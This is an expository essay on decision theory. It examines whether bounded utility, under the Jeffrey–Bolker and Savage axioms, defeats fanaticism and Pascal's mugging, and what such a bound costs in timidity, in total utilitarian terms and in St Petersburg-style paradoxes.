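The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which the agent ranks propositions instead of acts. A proposition's value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. The only gambles are those that the agent's picture of the world already contains, so the agent cannot create new ones by attaching arbitrary consequences to arbitrary events.

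A central axiom, averaging, states that if two incompatible propositions differ in value and neither has probability zero, the proposition that one or the other is true has a value strictly between theirs. Every proposition must therefore have a finite value. If A were worth infinity and B were worth 10, "A or B" would also be worth infinity, the same as A. But as Kennaway notes, the values can be unbounded both above and below. The theory allows the lottery that pays n units but not the St Petersburg lottery paid in utility.

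The axioms restrict the agent's beliefs. Prospects may get better without limit, but their probabilities must shrink fast enough to keep every average finite. An agent who gave a one-in-a-trillion credence to playing the St Petersburg lottery would assign infinite value to the proposition "I play it", which the axioms forbid. The commenter who raised the objection about credence against Kennaway also said he preferred Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms to Savage's. Those axioms also rule out such credences, unless utility is bounded and the prizes are stated in something other than utility, such as dollars.

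In this theory, the preferences may not determine whether utility is bounded. Suppose the values run from 0 upwards without limit, and a proposition that is certain to be true has value 1. Replace the value u of each proposition with u/(1 + u), and multiply its probability by (1 + u)/2. The new probabilities still add up correctly, the new values are still averages, and the ranking of propositions is unchanged, but every value is now below 1. The same agent can therefore be described as having unbounded utility with one set of beliefs, or bounded utility with another. Such a conversion exists unless the values are unbounded both above and below.

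## Does the theorem defeat Pascal's mugging and fanaticism?

According to fanaticism, for any finite good and any probability above zero, some other finite good is so large that having it with that probability is better than having the first one for certain. Harris's *Summary* of Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) gives the example of a donor with £1,500. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will very likely save a life with the money. Another wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives could continue indefinitely, but its staff admit that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic gives to the second charity if the possible future is good enough.

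Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which someone exploits this attitude. In the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun promises Pascal a fantastic reward for his wallet. The victim is almost certain that the mugger is lying, but if the value at stake is large enough, it outweighs the improbability, even though every outcome has a finite value.

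### Fanaticism and the upper bound

An agent who maximises expected utility is fanatical if and only if their utility is unbounded above, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Let getting nothing have utility 0. A chance p of a good y then has expected utility p × u(y), which exceeds the utility of a sure good x exactly when u(y) is greater than u(x)/p. If utility is unbounded above, some y meets this condition however small p is, but if utility is bounded above, no y meets it once p is small enough.

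So no agent who obeys P1 to P7 is fanatical. The axioms also bound utility from below, so they exclude negative fanaticism, the view that any sure finite loss is better than some tiny risk of a large enough loss. Yudkowsky's mugger relies on this view because the mugger makes a threat.

Suppose an agent assigns utility n/(n + 1,000) to saving n lives. Saving more people is always better, but the utility never reaches 1. Saving ten people has utility 10/1,010, so the agent prefers saving ten people for certain to any chance below about 0.99% of saving any number of people. If $5 is worth as much to the agent as a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving one life, the $5 has a utility of about one-millionth. A mugger who promises to save lives in return for $5 will get nothing from this agent, whatever number he names, unless the agent thinks the chance that he will keep his promise is at least about one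 in a million.

### Does the mugging rest on a contradiction?

Sniffnoy, who took Fishburn's theorem as a reason to accept bounded utility, also argues that the original mugging arises only from contradictory assumptions. People assume that utility can be unbounded and that expected utility still works for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Sniffnoy thinks that giving up either assumption removes the problem.

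However, a single offer from a mugger can have finitely many outcomes. If the agent considers only whether the mugger will keep his word, paying and refusing are both simple acts, and P1 to P6 require the agent to rank them by expected utility. Suppose the agent rejects P7 and assigns utility n to saving n lives. If the agent has a credence of one in 10³⁰ that the mugger will keep a promise to save 10⁴⁰ people, paying saves an expected 10¹⁰ people. The agent therefore pays the $5, and these preferences are consistent.

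The agent could still refuse if its credence in a promise fell fast enough as the promise grew. If its credence in a promise to save n people never exceeded 1 in n million, the expected number saved would never exceed a millionth, and no promise would be worth $5. Savage's axioms permit such beliefs, but it is hard to see what would justify them. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so an agent who considers simpler hypotheses more probable has little reason to penalise larger promises so heavily. A comment under Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) adds that such a penalty makes sense at most for the claim that one's own decision affects a vast number of people. It doesn't make a vast universe improbable, since the people in it could all be making ordinary decisions of their own.

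The contradiction appears when the agent considers every possible hypothesis at once. Peter de Blanc published a result of this kind in 2007. Suppose an agent gives some credence to every hypothesis that a computer program could describe, and has a computable, unbounded utility function. One such program draws a level of utility at random, with the probabilities of the St Petersburg lottery, and then searches for an outcome at least that good. The agent must give this program some credence, and an infinite expected utility multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Keeping the $5 therefore also has infinite expected utility, if its expected utility is defined at all, so the calculation no longer gives a reason to pay. Sniffnoy's diagnosis is right about this version, but an agent who rejects P7 can still lose money to a single mugger.

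Some theories try to keep unbounded utility and give up P2 instead. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this doesn't prevent fanaticism, because a long shot still gets some weight, and a large enough utility makes up for how small that weight is. Ignoring every outcome whose probability is below some threshold does prevent it. But a 50% chance of ten happy years covers countless ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability, and an agent who ignored them all would see no value in that chance.

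### The price of a bound

The agent who values n lives at n/(n + 1,000) would rather save a million people for certain than take a 99.8% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰, because saving a million already has a utility of 0.999. Beckstead and Thomas call this caution timidity. A timid agent sometimes refuses to trade a payoff for a slightly less probable one, no matter how much larger the new payoff is.

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps making offers that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the ticket gives 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 1 in 10²¹. Someone who prefers the last ticket to the first is on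 the way to fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but not the last to the first, violates transitivity. Savage's axioms exclude both, so his agent must be timid and refuse one of the exchanges. For example, an agent who values n years at n/(n + 1,000) accepts six exchanges and refuses the seventh, which would turn a million years into ten million and lower the probability by less than 0.1 percentage points.

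Timidity looks worse when the payoff is unlikely whatever the agent chooses. In a variant of another of their examples, a raffle has a 10% chance of starting a rescue machine. Once started, the machine has a 99% chance of working properly and saving 10¹⁵ people; otherwise it saves a million. The agent in our example refuses an upgrade that would let the machine save 10¹⁶ people when it works properly but one person fewer when it doesn't.

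With a higher bound, such choices arise only at larger numbers. If 10⁴⁰ replaces 1,000 in the formula, nothing is worth more than about 10⁴⁰ times as much as saving one life, and the agent accepts the upgrade. But $5 now has a utility of only about 10⁻⁴³, so the agent also pays a mugger who promises to save 10⁴⁰ people and has a one-in-10³⁰ chance of telling the truth. An agent can therefore obey all seven axioms and not be a fanatic, yet still pay the mugger.

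### Total utilitarianism

Total utilitarians hold that the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it. A happy life therefore adds as much to a world of ten billion people as to a world of ten. If utility is proportional to this value and populations can be arbitrarily large, utility has no bound.

Yudkowsky rejected bounded utility on these grounds. He also wrote, in a remark quoted in a comment under Christiano's post, that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loves life without any upper bound. Sniffnoy replies that when ethical assumptions contradict the mathematics, the error isn't in the mathematics. But the mathematics doesn't show that the axioms are true, and someone may be more confident that each additional life matters as much as the one before than that P7 holds for acts with infinitely many consequences.

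A total utilitarian could also accept the bound by separating utility from value. The formula n/(n + 1,000) ranks outcomes in the same order as n itself, so the agent can agree that every life adds equally to the value of the world and use the formula only to decide about risks. But the resulting caution can be bad for everybody. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ people are in danger. One option saves a random million of them for certain, and the other has a 99.8% chance of saving them all. The agent chooses the first option, even though it gives each person only 1 chance in 10⁹⁴ of surviving and the second gives each person a 99.8% chance.

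### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

A bound can also make choices depend on unrelated events. Suppose utility depends on the total number of good lives in history, by the same formula, and that each person saved adds one. If there are no other lives, saving ten people for certain has a utility of 0.0099, and a 1-in-200 chance of saving 10,000 has an expected utility of only 0.0045. Now add a million good lives in ancient Egypt. The gamble then adds about five times as much expected utility as the safe option, so the agent should gamble. Wilkinson presents this dependence on ancient Egypt as one of the objections to rejecting fanaticism, and Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about distant galaxies.

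Not every bounded utility function has this feature. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes one that adds a bounded utility for the agent's own surroundings to a separate one for the rest of the universe. What happens far away then makes no difference to choices about what happens nearby. The drawback is that once things far away are going well enough, no further improvement there can make up for a large loss nearby, however many people it benefits.

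Wilkinson's further argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, because we know even less about it than about Egypt. Someone who rejects fanaticism, and thinks that known facts about distant events should never affect a choice, must consider some risky option no better than some safe one, whatever happened in the Indus Valley. But with the right kind of uncertainty about the valley, the risky option gives at least as high a chance as the safe one of reaching any given total of value, and a higher chance for some totals, so it has to be better. The person therefore has a reason to prefer the risky option, but knows in advance that research on the valley would remove that reason, whatever it found. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

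Russell replies that fanatics are in the same position. If utility is unbounded, there can be two independent St Petersburg lotteries, one of which has slightly better prizes and is therefore better overall. But once its result is known, whatever it is, the prize is finite and worth less than the other lottery. Wilkinson's objection relies on the principle that an option cannot be better if it would be no better given any answer to some question. This principle therefore counts against fanaticism. Expected utility with a bounded utility function satisfies it, at least if probabilities add up over infinitely many events, which Savage's axioms don't guarantee.

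However, P2 applies only to finitely many events at a time, and in that form it is compatible with fanaticism. Russell also proves that P2 implies fanaticism about gains or about losses when combined with a few other assumptions, including the view that known distant facts never matter. He calls the situation unstable and does not take a side.

### Arguing from the axioms or from the value of lives

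*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives new support, independent of P7, to the argument from the axioms to bounded utility. In its example, Lin values money without limit and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. Someone offers her $100 plus a ticket to an independent game with the same prizes in exchange for her ticket. Travelling to make the exchange costs $50, so she expects to end up $50 ahead and sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the exchange and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused even if the other ticket had won a billion dollars.

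Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for P2, such as avoiding plans of this kind, equally support a version for infinitely many events, under which an act that is better than another given each event must be better overall. Lin cannot satisfy this principle. Given any result of the first game, she prefers the second ticket, and given any result of the second game, she prefers the first ticket, so she would have to prefer each ticket to the other.

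They keep this stronger principle and completeness but give up the Archimedean axiom, which, like P6, excludes infinite differences in value. In the resulting theory, the value of goods cannot keep doubling forever, but one good can be infinitely better than another, so any chance of the better good is better than the lesser good for certain. An agent could therefore turn down Pascal's mugging and still accept Pascal's wager.

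Christiano's argument needs neither completeness nor transitivity. It uses prizes worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. A lottery gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. We then replace "nothing" with a coin toss between nothing and the first prize, and each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize. Every replacement is an improvement, but the probability of each outcome is the same as before. If infinitely many improvements make a lottery better, this lottery is better than itself.

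Leaving some lotteries unranked doesn't avoid this result unless the theory excludes the lottery altogether, as Wakker's does. Christiano considers giving up unbounded utility by far the easiest solution. For people who cannot give it up, he suggests the more drastic step of no longer describing uncertainty with probabilities.

Russell and Isaacs themselves see some force in the case against bounded utility. They cite the philosopher Vann McGee, who objects that if utility is bounded, there must be some future date at which a thousand years of utter happiness would be worth less than a Snickers bar today. They also discuss a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough life. His preferences seem fine to them, and they find similar cases about saving people from harm even more persuasive. They also distrust the intuition that it is foolish to pay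 a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous reward, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others would pay to save 2,000.

Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Such a theory must violate at least one of Savage's axioms if it applies to all his acts. Goodsell later adds the requirement that the ranking of prospects stays the same when all utilities are rescaled and reverses when their signs are reversed, and shows that this requirement is consistent with the theory.

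Unbounded utility causes a problem even without P7, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. Russell restates their argument in terms of happy lives. Let W be a St Petersburg lottery that creates 2, 4, 8, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Lotteries X and Y also depend on a separate fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life, and if it lands tails, X creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. Y is the same with heads and tails exchanged. X and Y each create 1, 3, 7, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. That is one life fewer than W at each probability, so W should be better than each of them. But X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W.

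Seidenfeld and colleagues give up the assumption that lotteries with the same probabilities for the same prizes are equally good. Russell would keep that assumption and instead doubts that one can always compare two lotteries without considering what is going on elsewhere. He also describes a theory of Christian Tarsney's that gives up completeness. In that theory, one option is better than another only if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. This implies that if nothing else in the world is uncertain, paying Pascal's mugger is neither better nor worse than refusing.
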